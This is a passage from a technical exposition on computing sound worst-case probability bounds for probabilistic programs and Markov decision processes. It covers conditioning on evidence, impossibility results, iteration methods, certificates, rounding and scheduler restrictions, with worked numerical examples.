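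Other systems, such as the controller of a power grid, are supposed to run indefinitely. Counting divergence as harm would give them a bound of 1 even if they worked perfectly, so the useful quantity is the probability of ever reaching a catastrophic state. This can also be 1, for a better reason. If a scheduler can cause a catastrophe with probability 0.001 in each round, the probability of at least one catastrophe in 1,000 rounds is

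1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63,

and over an unlimited run it is 1. A regulator would have to set a period, such as a year of operation, and require a bound for that period. A model with a fixed number of rounds, each certain to finish, also has no divergence to count.

Sometimes divergence is possible only because the model allows an unrealistic scheduler. Morgan describes a group of processors that choose a leader by passing tokens at random until one holds them all. In one version, each processor picks the recipient at random from all the others. Morgan notes that this version still ends with probability 1 even if the processors run at different speeds, provided the scheduler never leaves one waiting forever.

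An analyst can exclude starvation from a model if something in the real system prevents it. In the idling example, a hardware timer might force the task to start after at most 100 idle rounds. Every run then ends, and the bound is 0.01 under all three conventions. If the timer can fail, that failure belongs in the model. If it fails with probability 0.001 and the scheduler then idles forever, the probability of ending in catastrophe is still at most 0.01, but the greatest probability of catastrophe or divergence is 0.001 + 0.999 · 0.01, or about 0.011.

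## What happens to the bound when the model is conditioned on evidence?

All the bounds so far apply to a run that hasn't started. Once a system is running, its operators have sensor readings, and a bound that ignores them can be far too high. *noDice* (Gürtler and Kaminski, 2026) gives the example of a plane that is about to land while a vehicle crosses the runway. The vehicle can be to the left of the runway, on it or to its right, and it starts on the left. In each of three time steps, the scheduler picks a speed, and the vehicle moves one position to the right with probability 0.5 if slow and 0.75 if fast. After each step, a sensor reports the true position with probability 0.9 and otherwise one of the three positions at random.

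Without any readings, the worst-case probability that the vehicle ends on the runway is about 0.44. If the three readings are "left", "on the runway" and "right", it falls to about 0.036.

Conditioning means keeping only the runs that match the evidence and rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1. For a scheduler σ, let n_σ be the probability that a run matches the evidence and ends in catastrophe, and let d_σ be the probability that it matches the evidence. The worst-case conditional probability is

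sup n_σ/d_σ, taken over all schedulers σ with d_σ > 0.

### Coins still don't help the adversary, but memory can

Suppose the adversary follows scheduler σ with probability t and scheduler τ otherwise. Both n and d are then weighted averages, and the conditional probability is

(t·n_σ + (1 − t)·n_τ) / (t·d_σ + (1 − t)·d_τ) = w·(n_σ/d_σ) + (1 − w)·(n_τ/d_τ),

where w = t·d_σ / (t·d_σ + (1 − t)·d_τ). This is again an average of the two schedulers' conditional probabilities, though with new weights that favour the scheduler under which the evidence is likelier. It can't exceed the larger of the two, so convex closure doesn't raise the bound. If the evidence is impossible under τ, then n_τ and d_τ are both 0, and the mixture has the same conditional probability as σ.

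A scheduler's memory matters more when the model is conditioned on evidence. Suppose an alarm sounds at the start of half of all shifts. The operator then either runs a test or does nothing. The test causes a catastrophe with probability 1/2, and otherwise it sounds the alarm and ends safely. We learn only that the alarm sounded at some point. If the operator always runs the test, the conditional probability of catastrophe is (1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3. If the operator runs it only after an early alarm, the probability rises to (1/4)/(1/2) = 1/2, because skipping the test on the other shifts removes safe runs that match the evidence. A search over schedulers that can't remember the early alarm would return 1/3, which is an unsound bound. Adding a flag for the early alarm to the state fixes this.

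### When the safer option is worse

Gürtler and Kaminski give a small program in which the adversary does better by choosing the option that looks less dangerous. The program first flips a fair coin. After heads, the run always matches the evidence, and catastrophe follows with probability 0.75. After tails, the adversary picks one of two options.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of matching the evidence after tails | 0.5 | 0.05 |
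| Probability of catastrophe after tails, given the evidence | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| n for the whole program | 0.375 + 0.125 = 0.5 | 0.375 + 0.00125 = 0.37625 |
| d for the whole program | 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 + 0.025 = 0.525 |
| n/d | 2/3 | 301/420 ≈ 0.717 |

Considered alone, option 1 is ten times as dangerous as option 2. But even option 1 is safer than heads, so the adversary raises the conditional probability of catastrophe by choosing option 2, which removes most of the tails runs that match the evidence. The adversary's best choice depends on the probability of catastrophe after heads. If that were 0.55 instead of 0.75, option 1 would be worse, with a conditional probability of 0.533 against 0.526 for option 2. The two options are equally bad when the probability after heads is 0.575.

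A tool that resolved the choice locally would report 2/3, which is not a sound bound. Dividing the greatest n by the greatest d also gives 0.5/0.75 = 2/3. Dividing the greatest n by the least d gives 0.5/0.525 ≈ 0.95, which is sound but loose.

### What the impossibility theorem excludes

Without nondeterministic choices, the backward rules for expectation transformers need only a small change to handle conditioning. The thesis chapter *Conditioning* carries two probabilities backwards as a pair, n for the catastrophe and the evidence occurring together and d for the evidence, and divides n by d only at the end. In one of its examples, a fair coin sets x to 0 or 1. A second variable y is then 0 with probability 4/5 if x = 0 and 1/2 if x = 1, and the evidence is y = 0. If the catastrophe is x = 1, the pair (n, d) is (0, 4/5) for x = 0 and (1/2, 1/2) for x = 1. Averaging gives (1/4, 13/20),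 so the conditional probability of catastrophe is 5/13.

With a scheduler, applying the rules also requires choosing between pairs. In Gürtler and Kaminski's program, the pairs after tails are (0.25, 0.5) and (0.0025, 0.05). The right choice depends on what happens after heads, so it cannot be determined from these two pairs alone.

Olmedo, Gretz and colleagues turned this difficulty into a theorem in *Conditioning in Probabilistic Programming*, and their 2018 journal article of the same name also reports the impossibility. The theorem is about the least conditional expected value of a variable x from a fixed starting state. Suppose a method assigns to each program some mathematical object from which we can read this value. The object may contain any other information as well. The method is inductive if it meets two conditions:

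- The object for a probabilistic choice depends only on the objects for its two branches and on the probability p.
- The object for a nondeterministic choice depends only on the objects for its two options, and it equals one of them.

The theorem states that no inductive method exists, even for programs that contain only assignments, observations and the two kinds of choice.

The proof uses a program that sets x to 1 with probability 1/2 and otherwise lets the scheduler choose. The first option sets x to 2. The second violates the evidence with probability 1/2 and otherwise sets x to a number slightly above 2, say 2.1. The conditional expected values of the two options are 2 and 2.1, so the choice between them has the value 2, and its object must be that of the first option. The whole program then has the same value as if the second option didn't exist, which is (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5. But with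 the second option, the conditional expected value is

(½·1 + ¼·2.1)/(¾) ≈ 1.37,

which is lower, so the method gives the wrong answer.

The second condition is natural for a transformer, which resolves each choice when it reaches that choice. A semantics that keeps both options open doesn't meet the condition, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Gürtler and Kaminski define the meaning of a program as a convex set of distributions whose probabilities may add up to less than 1. The missing probability is the probability that an observation fails. These sets compose in the usual way, and the division by d happens once, after the whole program.

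### Testing one bound at a time

A transformer can still check whether a given λ is a sound bound. Each run scores 1 − λ if it matches the evidence and ends in catastrophe, −λ if it matches the evidence and ends safely, and 0 if it doesn't match. The expected score under σ is n_σ − λ·d_σ, which is at most 0 exactly when n_σ/d_σ is at most λ. Because this is an ordinary expected value, the usual backward rules can maximise it over σ, and λ is a sound bound if the maximum is at most 0.

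For λ = 0.72 in the program above, the expected score after heads is 0.75 − 0.72 = 0.03. After tails it is 0.5·(0.5 − 0.72) = −0.11 for option 1 and 0.05·(0.05 − 0.72) = −0.0335 for option 2. The scheduler picks the larger, so the score for the whole program is

½·0.03 + ½·(−0.0335) = −0.00175,

and 0.72 is a sound bound. For λ = 0.7 the same calculation gives 0.00875, so 0.7 is too low. The scheduler prefers option 1 only if λ is below 0.55, so λ provides the information about the rest of the program that a purely local rule lacks.

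*Fast Computation of Conditional Probabilities in MDPs and Markov Chain Families* (Češka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) proves that this test is correct for Markov decision processes and uses it to search for the worst case, narrowing the range of possible values with each test. If the process has no loops, a single test takes time proportional to the size of the process. Conditional expected costs are much harder. Even without loops, deciding whether one exceeds a given limit is PSPACE-complete.

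An older method, by Christel Baier and colleagues, sends every run that can no longer match the evidence back to the start. The ordinary worst-case probability in the new model equals the conditional one in the old. In the example, it is the least solution of

y = max(0.5 + 0.25y, 0.37625 + 0.475y),

which is again 301/420. Testing a guess for y by Park induction is the same calculation as the score test. However, the restarts add loops to a model that may have had none, and Češka and colleagues note that loops back to the start are among the hardest cases for standard algorithms. On their benchmarks, the new method is up to several orders of magnitude faster.

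### Conditioning whole programs

noDice, the language with unnamed nondeterministic flips, applies this test to programs in four steps:

1. It translates the program into two logical formulas, in which each flip is a variable. One formula gives the output, and the other is true if all observations succeed.
2. It combines the formulas into a decision diagram, a graph that tests one flip after another and ends in an output or in "rejected". The diagram merges identical parts and skips flips that make no difference.
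3. It turns each node into a state of a Markov decision process. At a random flip the process branches with the given probabilities, and at a nondeterministic flip the scheduler chooses.
4. It finds the greatest probability of reaching a given output, on condition that the run isn't rejected.

Gürtler and Kaminski prove that this equals the greatest probability of the output over the program's rescaled distributions. For the runway, this maximum is the 3.6% above. The worst scheduler keeps the vehicle slow, but makes it go fast in the last step if it is still on the left.

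The diagram has to test the flips in program order because the order determines which results the adversary has seen. Tools for purely random programs can reorder the tests to make the diagram smaller.

Gürtler and Kaminski compared noDice with the model checker Storm, which they gave a direct encoding of the same problems.

| Largest instance of each problem | noDice | Storm |
|---|---|---|
| Runway with 45 positions and 45 readings | 1.5 s | 8.7 s |
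| Collecting coupons from bowls that the scheduler picks | 7.4 s | 26 s |
| Logic puzzle with 40 variables, all set by the scheduler | 20 s | more than 20 min |
| Packets forwarded through a network | 67 s | 0.08 s |
| Exchange of contracts with a dishonest party | 233 s | 0.33 s |

On the large runway problem, noDice's processes had about 2,200 states in total and Storm's had a million. noDice does best when a model has many variables, while Storm does best when a few variables describe the whole state. noDice spends almost all of its time building the diagrams, which can grow exponentially with the number of flips. Its language also excludes loops, continuous distributions and numbers without an upper limit.

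### Evidence from a program that may not end

With loops, we also have to decide whether a run that never ends matches the evidence. In an example from *Conditioning in Probabilistic Programming*, a program runs forever with probability 1/2 and otherwise flips two fair coins. The evidence is that at least one coin shows heads. If the catastrophe is heads on the second coin, the program reaches it with probability 1/4, and every run that does so matches the evidence.

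| Treatment of runs that never end | Conditional probability |
|---|---|
| They match the evidence and are harmless | (1/4)/(7/8) = 2/7 |
| They match the evidence and count as harm | (3/4)/(7/8) = 6/7 |
| They don't match the evidence | (1/4)/(3/8) = 2/3 |

The paper's semantics counts diverging runs, because no observation fails in them, and so gives 2/7. This is the appropriate probability if we know only that no observation has failed so far. If we also know that the program has finished, the probability is 2/3, so 2/7 would be an unsound bound.

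### Evidence that is impossible under some schedulers

Liell-Cock and Staton condition programs with named choices by rescaling probabilities separately for each valuation of the names. They discard any valuation under which the evidence has probability 0. Their example is a family with one human child, who is a boy with probability 1/2, and one adopted alien child, for whom no probability is available. We learn that at least one child is a boy and want the probability that both are. That probability is 1/2 if the alien is a boy, since the evidence was then certain, and 0 if the alien is a girl. The answer is therefore the interval from 0 to 1/2.

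Češka and colleagues' method also covers families of models in which certain states must share a choice, much like choices with the same name. It can bound the conditional probability for millions of models at once.

Discarding cases where the evidence has probability 0 can make the bound jump. Suppose an adversary secretly puts a plant in condition A or B. In condition A, a warning light always stays green and the plant is safe. In condition B, the light stays green with probability δ, and the plant then explodes. If the light turns red, the operators shut the plant down safely. Once we see a green light, the worst-case conditional probability of an explosion is 1 for any δ above 0, even one in a billion. If δ is 0, condition B is discarded and the bound is 0.

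Liell-Cock and Staton describe their procedure as an instance of Walley's natural extension. If every distribution in the credal set gives the evidence a positive probability, Walley's rule is to update each one by Bayes' rule. The new upper probability is the λ at which the greatest expected score is 0, so Češka and colleagues' test also computes it. If some distributions give the evidence probability 0, Walley's theory has two rules. The natural extension, as Walley defines it, gives no information, so the bound on any catastrophe that the evidence doesn't rule out is 1. The regular extension discards those distributions and updates the rest, as Liell-Cock and Staton do.

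Discarding an option is right if the zero is exact, because the evidence then rules that option out. It is unsafe if the modeller rounded a small probability down to 0, for instance by assuming that a sensor never fails. In the plant example, this mistake lowers the bound from 1 to 0.

Evidence can also be impossible under every scheduler, which usually means that the model is wrong. noDice treats 0/0 as 0, so it would then report a catastrophe probability of 0. Češka and colleagues require a check beforehand that the evidence is possible under some scheduler. *Conditioning in Probabilistic Programming* ranks an undefined result below 0 when calculating least values. A demonic scheduler therefore makes the evidence impossible whenever it can, and the result is undefined even if the evidence is possible under other schedulers.

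The worst case can rise even if the evidence is likely under every scheduler. In the guess-first version of the coin program, x is true with probability exactly 1/2. Suppose we learn that the guess was right, but not what it was. Then x is certainly true if the adversary always guesses true and certainly false if it always guesses false, so the probability that x is true ranges from 0 to 1. Learning that the guess was wrong has the same effect, so the bound rises from 1/2 to 1 whichever we learn. Researchers in imprecise probability call this dilation. It can't happen with a single distribution, because the updated probabilities average out to the original one.

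A conditional bound of 1 therefore needn't mean that a system is badly designed. Before the plant starts, a regulator can assess the rule "keep running while the light is green, and shut down otherwise". Under this rule, an explosion requires both condition B and a green light, so its probability is at most δ under every scheduler. The regulator can use this bound to decide whether to approve the plant. Operators who have already seen a green light can't use it to bound the present danger, because it also counts the runs in which the light turned red. To get a figure between δ and 1, they would need to judge how plausible condition B was, for example by putting weights on theories, as the bounds by Bengio and colleagues do.

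### Why a fair coin is not a safe substitute

Gürtler and Kaminski warn that supplying that judgement by replacing each unknown choice with a fair coin can give a result arbitrarily far below the worst case, although it lets ordinary tools do the calculation. In the runway example, fair coins for the vehicle's speed give about 2.2% instead of 3.6%. For the family with the alien child, a fair coin gives the textbook answer of 1/3, while the upper probability is 1/2.

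Without evidence, replacing a single nondeterministic choice between two options with a fair coin flip gives a failure probability of at least half the worst case, because the coin picks the worse option half the time. With n choices, it can be as low as 1/2ⁿ of the worst case. This happens when an adversary who knows an n-bit password is replaced by one who guesses it with n coin flips.

With evidence, there is no limit even for one choice. If a fair coin picks the plant's condition, the probability of an explosion given a green light is

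(δ/2)/(1/2 + δ/2) = δ/(1 + δ).

For δ = 0.001 this is about 0.001, and it approaches 0 as δ shrinks, while the worst case stays at 1. The coin initially gives the two conditions equal weight, but observing the green light moves almost all the weight to condition A.

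## Is the computed number at least the true worst case?

The choice of semantics determines the worst-case probability p\*, but a program still has to calculate it. The program may stop a loop early, round its numbers or examine only some of the schedulers. Any of these can produce a number below p\*, which is an unsound bound.

### Loops cut off too early

A simple test case is the machine with a slow and a fast mode, kept in its slow mode. Each round ends in catastrophe with probability 0.01 and in a safe shutdown with probability 0.09, so the overall probability of catastrophe is 0.1.

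A program that follows the loop for ten rounds computes a catastrophe probability of 0.065. This is not a sound bound for the whole run, because it leaves out every catastrophe after the tenth round. The probability that the machine is still running at that point is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.349. Counting all these unfinished runs as catastrophes gives 0.414, which is a loose but sound bound.

| Rounds followed | Catastrophe so far | Catastrophe so far, or still running |
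|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.065 | 0.414 |
| 20 | 0.088 | 0.209 |
| 50 | 0.0995 | 0.1046 |
| 100 | 0.099997 | 0.100024 |

Zaiser, Murawski and Ong (2024), in *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops*, call the added probability the residual mass. They prove that adding it gives a sound bound after any number of rounds. The bound converges to the true probability if the program ends with probability 1, but some residual mass always remains if a loop may run forever.

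Conditioning on evidence makes residual mass more of a problem, because the probability of the evidence is then uncertain too. In one of their examples, someone throws a die until it shows a six, and we learn that every throw was even. The probability that there was only one throw is 2/3. If we follow the program for two throws, the residual mass is 1/9. The upper bound adds it to the numerator and subtracts it from the denominator, which gives

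(1/6 + 1/9)/(1/3 − 1/9) = 5/4.

This is sound but useless, since no probability exceeds 1. Following more throws brings it down.

Zaiser and colleagues' other method estimates how fast the residual mass shrinks. It looks for weights ν on the states that are at least as large as the starting probabilities and that one round of the loop turns into at most c·ν, for some c below 1. The probability of leaving the loop in a given state is then at most that state's weight divided by 1 − c. For the slow machine, c = 0.9 works with weight 1 on "running" and 0.01/0.9 on catastrophe. This gives a bound of 0.111 without following any rounds, or 0.104 if we follow ten rounds and apply the method only to the runs that remain. Such a ν doesn't exist for every loop, and neither method covers programs with a scheduler.

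With a scheduler, the residual-mass idea becomes iteration from above. We apply the loop rule repeatedly as before, but start with y = 1 instead of y = 0, so every unfinished run counts as a catastrophe. If the machine's scheduler can use both modes, ten steps give 0.071 starting from y = 0 and 0.414 starting from y = 1.

Iteration from below, usually called value iteration, has long been the standard method in model checkers. A common rule stops it when a step changes the values by less than some threshold, but a small change doesn't imply a small error. For the slow machine and a threshold of 0.001, this rule stops the iteration after 23 rounds at 0.091, with an error nine times the threshold.

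The computed number can be far below the true worst case. *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs* (Haddad and Monmege, 2016) describes a process that starts midway between two end states, each at least ten steps away. By symmetry, it reaches each with probability 1/2. The probability of reaching a given end in exactly ten steps is 1/2¹⁰, just under 0.001. With a stopping threshold of 0.001, the model checker PRISM therefore stopped after ten steps and reported 0.00098. With a threshold relative to the size of the values, it reported 0.198. In both cases, PRISM indicated that the calculation had converged.

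### When iteration from above gets stuck

Haddad and Monmege's remedy, interval iteration, computes lower and upper bounds together and stops when they are close. For the symmetric process, it took 10,548 steps and returned the interval from 0.4995 to 0.5005.

However, iteration from above can get stuck above the true worst case if the adversary can keep the run going forever. For the scheduler that can idle or start a task, the greatest probability of ending in catastrophe is 0.01, the least solution of z = max(z, 0.01). If we start with z = 1, every step gives max(1, 0.01) = 1. The number after n steps is the greatest probability that the run has ended in catastrophe or is still going, which is always 1 because the scheduler can idle at every step.

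The cause is an end component, a group of states in which some scheduler can stay forever. The values of these states depend on each other, so they can satisfy the equations even when they are too high. Haddad and Monmege give an example in which the scheduler can move back and forth between two states. The greatest probability of reaching the target is 0.5 from either state, but the equations also hold if both have the value 1.

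To fix this, a tool can merge each end component into a single state and keep only the options that may lead out of it. For the idling scheduler, this removes the option to idle and leaves z = 0.01. If no option leads out and the component contains no catastrophe, the merged state counts as safe. Merging doesn't change the greatest probability of catastrophe, because a scheduler inside the component can reach, with probability 1, the state whose exit is most likely to lead to catastrophe. For the least probability, the tool can instead set the value in the component to 0, because a scheduler can avoid catastrophe by staying there forever.

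After merging, every run reaches an end state with probability 1 under every scheduler, so the equations have only one solution and both iterations converge to it. Suppose that from every state, under every scheduler, some path of at most I steps leads to an end state, and let η be the smallest positive probability in the model. Haddad and Monmege prove that the gap between the two results after n·I steps is at most (1 − ηᴵ)ⁿ. For the symmetric process, I is 10 and η is 1/2, so the bound guarantees a gap of at most 0.001 within about 71,000 steps, nearly seven times as many as the iterations needed.

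### Testing a bound in one step

By Park induction, any guess that one application of the loop rule doesn't increase is a sound upper bound, so a bound doesn't have to come from iteration. Let F be one application of the rule, and suppose F(x) ≤ x for a guess x, which may have a different value for each state. Iteration from below starts at 0, which is at most x. If a value y in the sequence is at most x, then the next value is too, since F(y) ≤ F(x) ≤ x because raising the input of F never lowers its output. Every value in the sequence is therefore at most x, and so is their limit, p\*.

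The test is sound even if the model has end components. For the idling scheduler, the guesses 0.01 and 0.5 both pass, and 0.5 is sound but loose.

*Optimistic Value Iteration* (Hartmanns and Kaminski, 2019) combines the test with iteration from below, which usually gets close to the true value. The algorithm iterates for a while, then tests a slightly higher guess. On the slow machine, fifty rounds give 0.0995. A guess of 0.1005 then passes, because one step lowers it to 0.01 + 0.9·0.1005 = 0.10045. A guess of 0.07 after ten rounds would fail, because one step raises it to 0.073, and the algorithm would keep iterating. The algorithm doesn't have to transform the model first.

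For models with infinitely many states, a quantity V that meets the same condition is called a supermartingale. Its expected value after the next step is never above its present value, whatever the scheduler does. Suppose V is never negative and is at least 1 in every catastrophic state. If we stop each run when it reaches a catastrophe, the expected value of V never rises above its starting value. The probability of catastrophe can't exceed that expected value, so the starting value of V is a sound bound.

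As an example, suppose a firm's debt rises by 1 each month with a probability that the adversary picks, up to 1/3, and otherwise falls by 1. The debt starts at 0 and can become negative without limit, since the firm can save. The firm fails if the debt ever reaches 10. Let V = 2ᵈ⁻¹⁰ for a debt of d. If the probability of a rise is p, one month multiplies the expected value of V by

2p + (1 − p)/2 = 1/2 + 3p/2,

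which is at most 1 because p is at most 1/3. The probability of failure is therefore at most 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001, under every scheduler. Unrolling the model could not prove this, because some runs are still undecided after any number of months.

In *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) note that work on supermartingales uses this induction principle, and they use it to build certificates for finite Markov decision processes. A certificate is a small proof that another program can check. For an upper bound, it is a list of values, one per state, that passes the test.

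A lower bound on the worst case is harder to certify, but we need one to show that an upper bound is tight. Reversing the test isn't enough, because for the idling scheduler 0.5 ≤ max(0.5, 0.01) holds even though the worst case is only 0.01. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore also require a number for each state that limits its distance from the catastrophe along paths that use only options preserving the claimed value. If we claim 0.5, the only such option is idling, which never leads to the catastrophe, so the certificate fails. If we claim 0.01, starting the task preserves the value and can lead to the catastrophe in one step.

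### Rounding errors and software bugs

A sound method can still give an unsound number if the software is faulty. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) offers another alternative to interval iteration, but its published pseudocode has a small omission that affects one of 78 standard benchmark models. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues report this error in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025). They also found that an existing implementation of interval iteration for expected rewards never converges on some inputs.

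Rounding is a more common problem. Computers usually store about sixteen significant digits and round each result to the nearest number they can represent. If they kept only three decimal places, a true worst case of 0.1004 would become 0.100, which is too low to be a sound bound. Errors in the sixteenth digit seldom matter to a regulator, but they can make a certificate fail its test, which allows no error. Chatterjee and colleagues found that ordinary interval iteration produced many invalid certificates because of rounding.

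We can instead round every upper value up and every lower value down. With three decimal places, iteration from above for the slow machine then stops at 0.109, because the next step gives 0.1081, which rounds back up to 0.109. Iteration from below stops at 0.091. Both bounds are sound, but they never meet, however many steps we run. Kohlen and colleagues prove that this directed rounding keeps both bounds sound after any number of steps, while convergence is certain only in exact arithmetic. Their proof, checked in the proof assistant Isabelle, covers everything from the theory of Markov decision processes down to low-level code. They built the code into an existing model checker, where its speed is competitive with unverified tools.

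Chatterjee and colleagues check each result instead of proving the whole model checker correct. They extended the model checker Storm to produce certificates, then wrote a certificate checker that calculates with exact fractions and verified it in Isabelle. To get more valid certificates, they combined directed rounding with smoothing, which replaces each new value with a weighted average of the old and new ones. Either this method or an exact algorithm produced valid certificates for 396 of 447 benchmark models. Generating a certificate took up to twice as long as the ordinary calculation for the exact algorithm, and typically 1.5 to 4 times as long for interval iteration. The verified checker usually needs less than 30 seconds for a model with a million states. Checking certificates also exposed bugs in their additions to Storm.

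Such a certificate proves a bound for a Markov decision process. Chatterjee and colleagues have not verified the step in which a tool builds that process from a model description. This step determines what the adversary can see and whether two unknowns are the same. If the tool gets it wrong, the bound can be unsound for the program even when the certificate is valid.

### Three ways to search over named unknowns

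Liell-Cock and Staton's Haskell library offers three methods for programs with named choices. All three start from a decision diagram like those noDice builds. For fixed values of the unknowns, one pass over the diagram adds up the probabilities of all paths to the catastrophe.

**Enumeration** makes one pass for each combination of extreme values and takes the largest result. This is exact, but k unknowns require 2ᵏ passes. Liell-Cock and Staton point out that computing tight bounds is #P-hard in general, meaning at least as hard as a large class of counting problems for which nobody knows a fast algorithm.

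**Interval arithmetic** makes a single pass with ranges in place of numbers. Each branch of an unknown choice gets a weight anywhere from 0 to 1. The result always contains the true range, so its upper end is a sound bound. It can be loose because the calculation forgets that the two weights must add up to 1. If one option leads to catastrophe with probability 0.3 and the other with probability 0.2, the true range is 0.2 to 0.3, but the calculation gives

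[0, 1]·0.3 + [0, 1]·0.2 = [0, 0.5].

Interval arithmetic also treats two uses of the same name as separate unknowns. In the three-colour program with one name, the expected score is exactly 0, but interval arithmetic lets the probabilities of green and blue range separately from 0 to 1/2 and returns [−5, 5].

**Gradient search** starts with every unknown at 1/2, calculates how a small change in each would affect the result, and moves in the direction that raises the result. One pass computes both the result and all these effects. The result is linear in each unknown when the others are fixed, but with several unknowns the search can stop at a point that is only locally the worst.

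For example, suppose an accident depends on ten switches in unknown positions. Each open switch adds 0.01 to the probability of an accident, but if all ten are closed, an accident is certain. The search starts with each switch closed with probability 1/2. Increasing that probability by d for one switch lowers the accident probability by 0.01d and raises it by only (1/2)⁹d, or about 0.002d, because the other nine must also be closed. The search therefore opens every switch and returns 0.1, although the worst case is 1. Restarting from random points makes this error less likely but doesn't guarantee that the search finds the worst case.

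Liell-Cock and Staton compared the methods on urns with 2 to 15 colours, where the proportion of one colour is known and a chain of unknown choices divides up the rest. With 15 colours there are 13 unknowns, so enumeration needs 8,192 passes, and its running time grew exponentially. The running times of interval arithmetic and gradient search grew polynomially, and interval arithmetic was faster. Gradient search was accurate only up to nine colours, probably because the last colour appears only if no choice in the chain selects an earlier one, so changing any single unknown at the starting point has little effect.

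Interval arithmetic is a good first check for a safety bound. If the upper end of the interval is below the permitted limit, the analyst can stop. Otherwise, enumeration can determine whether the worst case exceeds the limit when there are few unknowns, while gradient search can show that it exceeds the limit but not that it stays within it.

Apart from statistical error, the same applies to methods that sample schedulers. D'Argenio and colleagues run simulations under many randomly selected schedulers and keep the most extreme result. This needs very little memory even for huge models, but the worst scheduler may be so rare that the sample misses it.

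### Worst cases that no scheduler reaches

With infinitely many options, there may be no worst scheduler, as in the first section's example, where the adversary picks a whole number n and catastrophe follows with probability 1 − 1/n.

The semantics of Zilberstein and colleagues closes its sets of distributions under limits, which here adds a distribution in which catastrophe is certain. This doesn't affect claims of the form "the probability is at most c", because if every distribution in a sequence satisfies such a claim, so does the limit. But a claim of the form "the probability is less than c" can hold under every scheduler and fail for the limit. In this example, the probability of catastrophe is less than 1 under every scheduler but equals 1 in the added distribution.

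As with convex closure, the error leaves bounds sound but can invalidate claims that a suitable scheduler exists. A regulator can avoid this error by writing limits as "at most".

A maximum can exist even when the adversary has infinitely many options. If the adversary can set a coin's bias to anything from 0.4 to 0.6, including the endpoints, one of the endpoints is worst for any single event. Haddad and Monmege use this to extend interval iteration to models whose transitions have ranges of probabilities. The worst choice in each state is at one of finitely many corner points, and the algorithm can find it without listing them all.

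### Unlimited and continuous choice

Unlimited choice causes a more serious problem in loops. Suppose a program starts with x = −1. In the first round, the adversary sets x to any whole number from 0 up. Each later round subtracts 1 until x reaches 0, when the program ends safely. Every run ends safely, so the probability of catastrophe or divergence is 0.

Iteration from above instead gives 1 at x = −1. After any number of rounds n, the run may still be going because the adversary may have picked a number larger than n. The value is therefore 1 after every finite number of steps, and also in the limit. This time no scheduler can stay in the loop forever, so there is no end component to merge. For x = 0, 1, 2 and so on, the value does reach 0 after a finite number of steps that depends on x. Applying the loop rule once more after taking the limit would give the correct value of 0 at x = −1,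 but the usual definition of a loop stops at the limit.

This is the obstacle behind Apt and Plotkin's theorem about unlimited choice. In Zilberstein and colleagues' semantics, it appears even without a loop. A command that sets x to any whole number would have one distribution for each n, in which x equals n with probability 1. As n grows, the probability of any particular value of x eventually becomes 0, so the limit puts all the probability on divergence. Because the sets are upper, adding divergence would also add every other distribution, and the bound would be 1 even though the command always terminates.

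Zilberstein and colleagues cite an observation by Dijkstra that makes this restriction more natural. A machine can't choose among infinitely many branches in a finite time, so a program that can produce infinitely many results by its own choices might also never finish. This argument doesn't apply to an unknown quantity in the environment, which isn't a computation. But a modeller can usually give such a quantity an upper limit, and if that limit is justified, the difficulty disappears.

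Continuous quantities, such as temperatures or waiting times, require a restriction on the schedulers. Suppose a temperature is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the scheduler causes a catastrophe exactly when the temperature lies in some set A. The probability of catastrophe is the length of A. Some sets are so irregular that no length is consistent with the ordinary rules of probability. If a scheduler used one, its probability of catastrophe would be undefined, and the supremum over all schedulers would include undefined terms. D'Argenio and colleagues therefore require every scheduler to be a measurable function, which ensures that each has a well-defined probability distribution over runs, and define the worst case as the supremum over these schedulers. The restriction matters little in practice, because any rule that compares temperatures with a list of thresholds is measurable,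 and proving that the irregular sets exist requires the axiom of choice.
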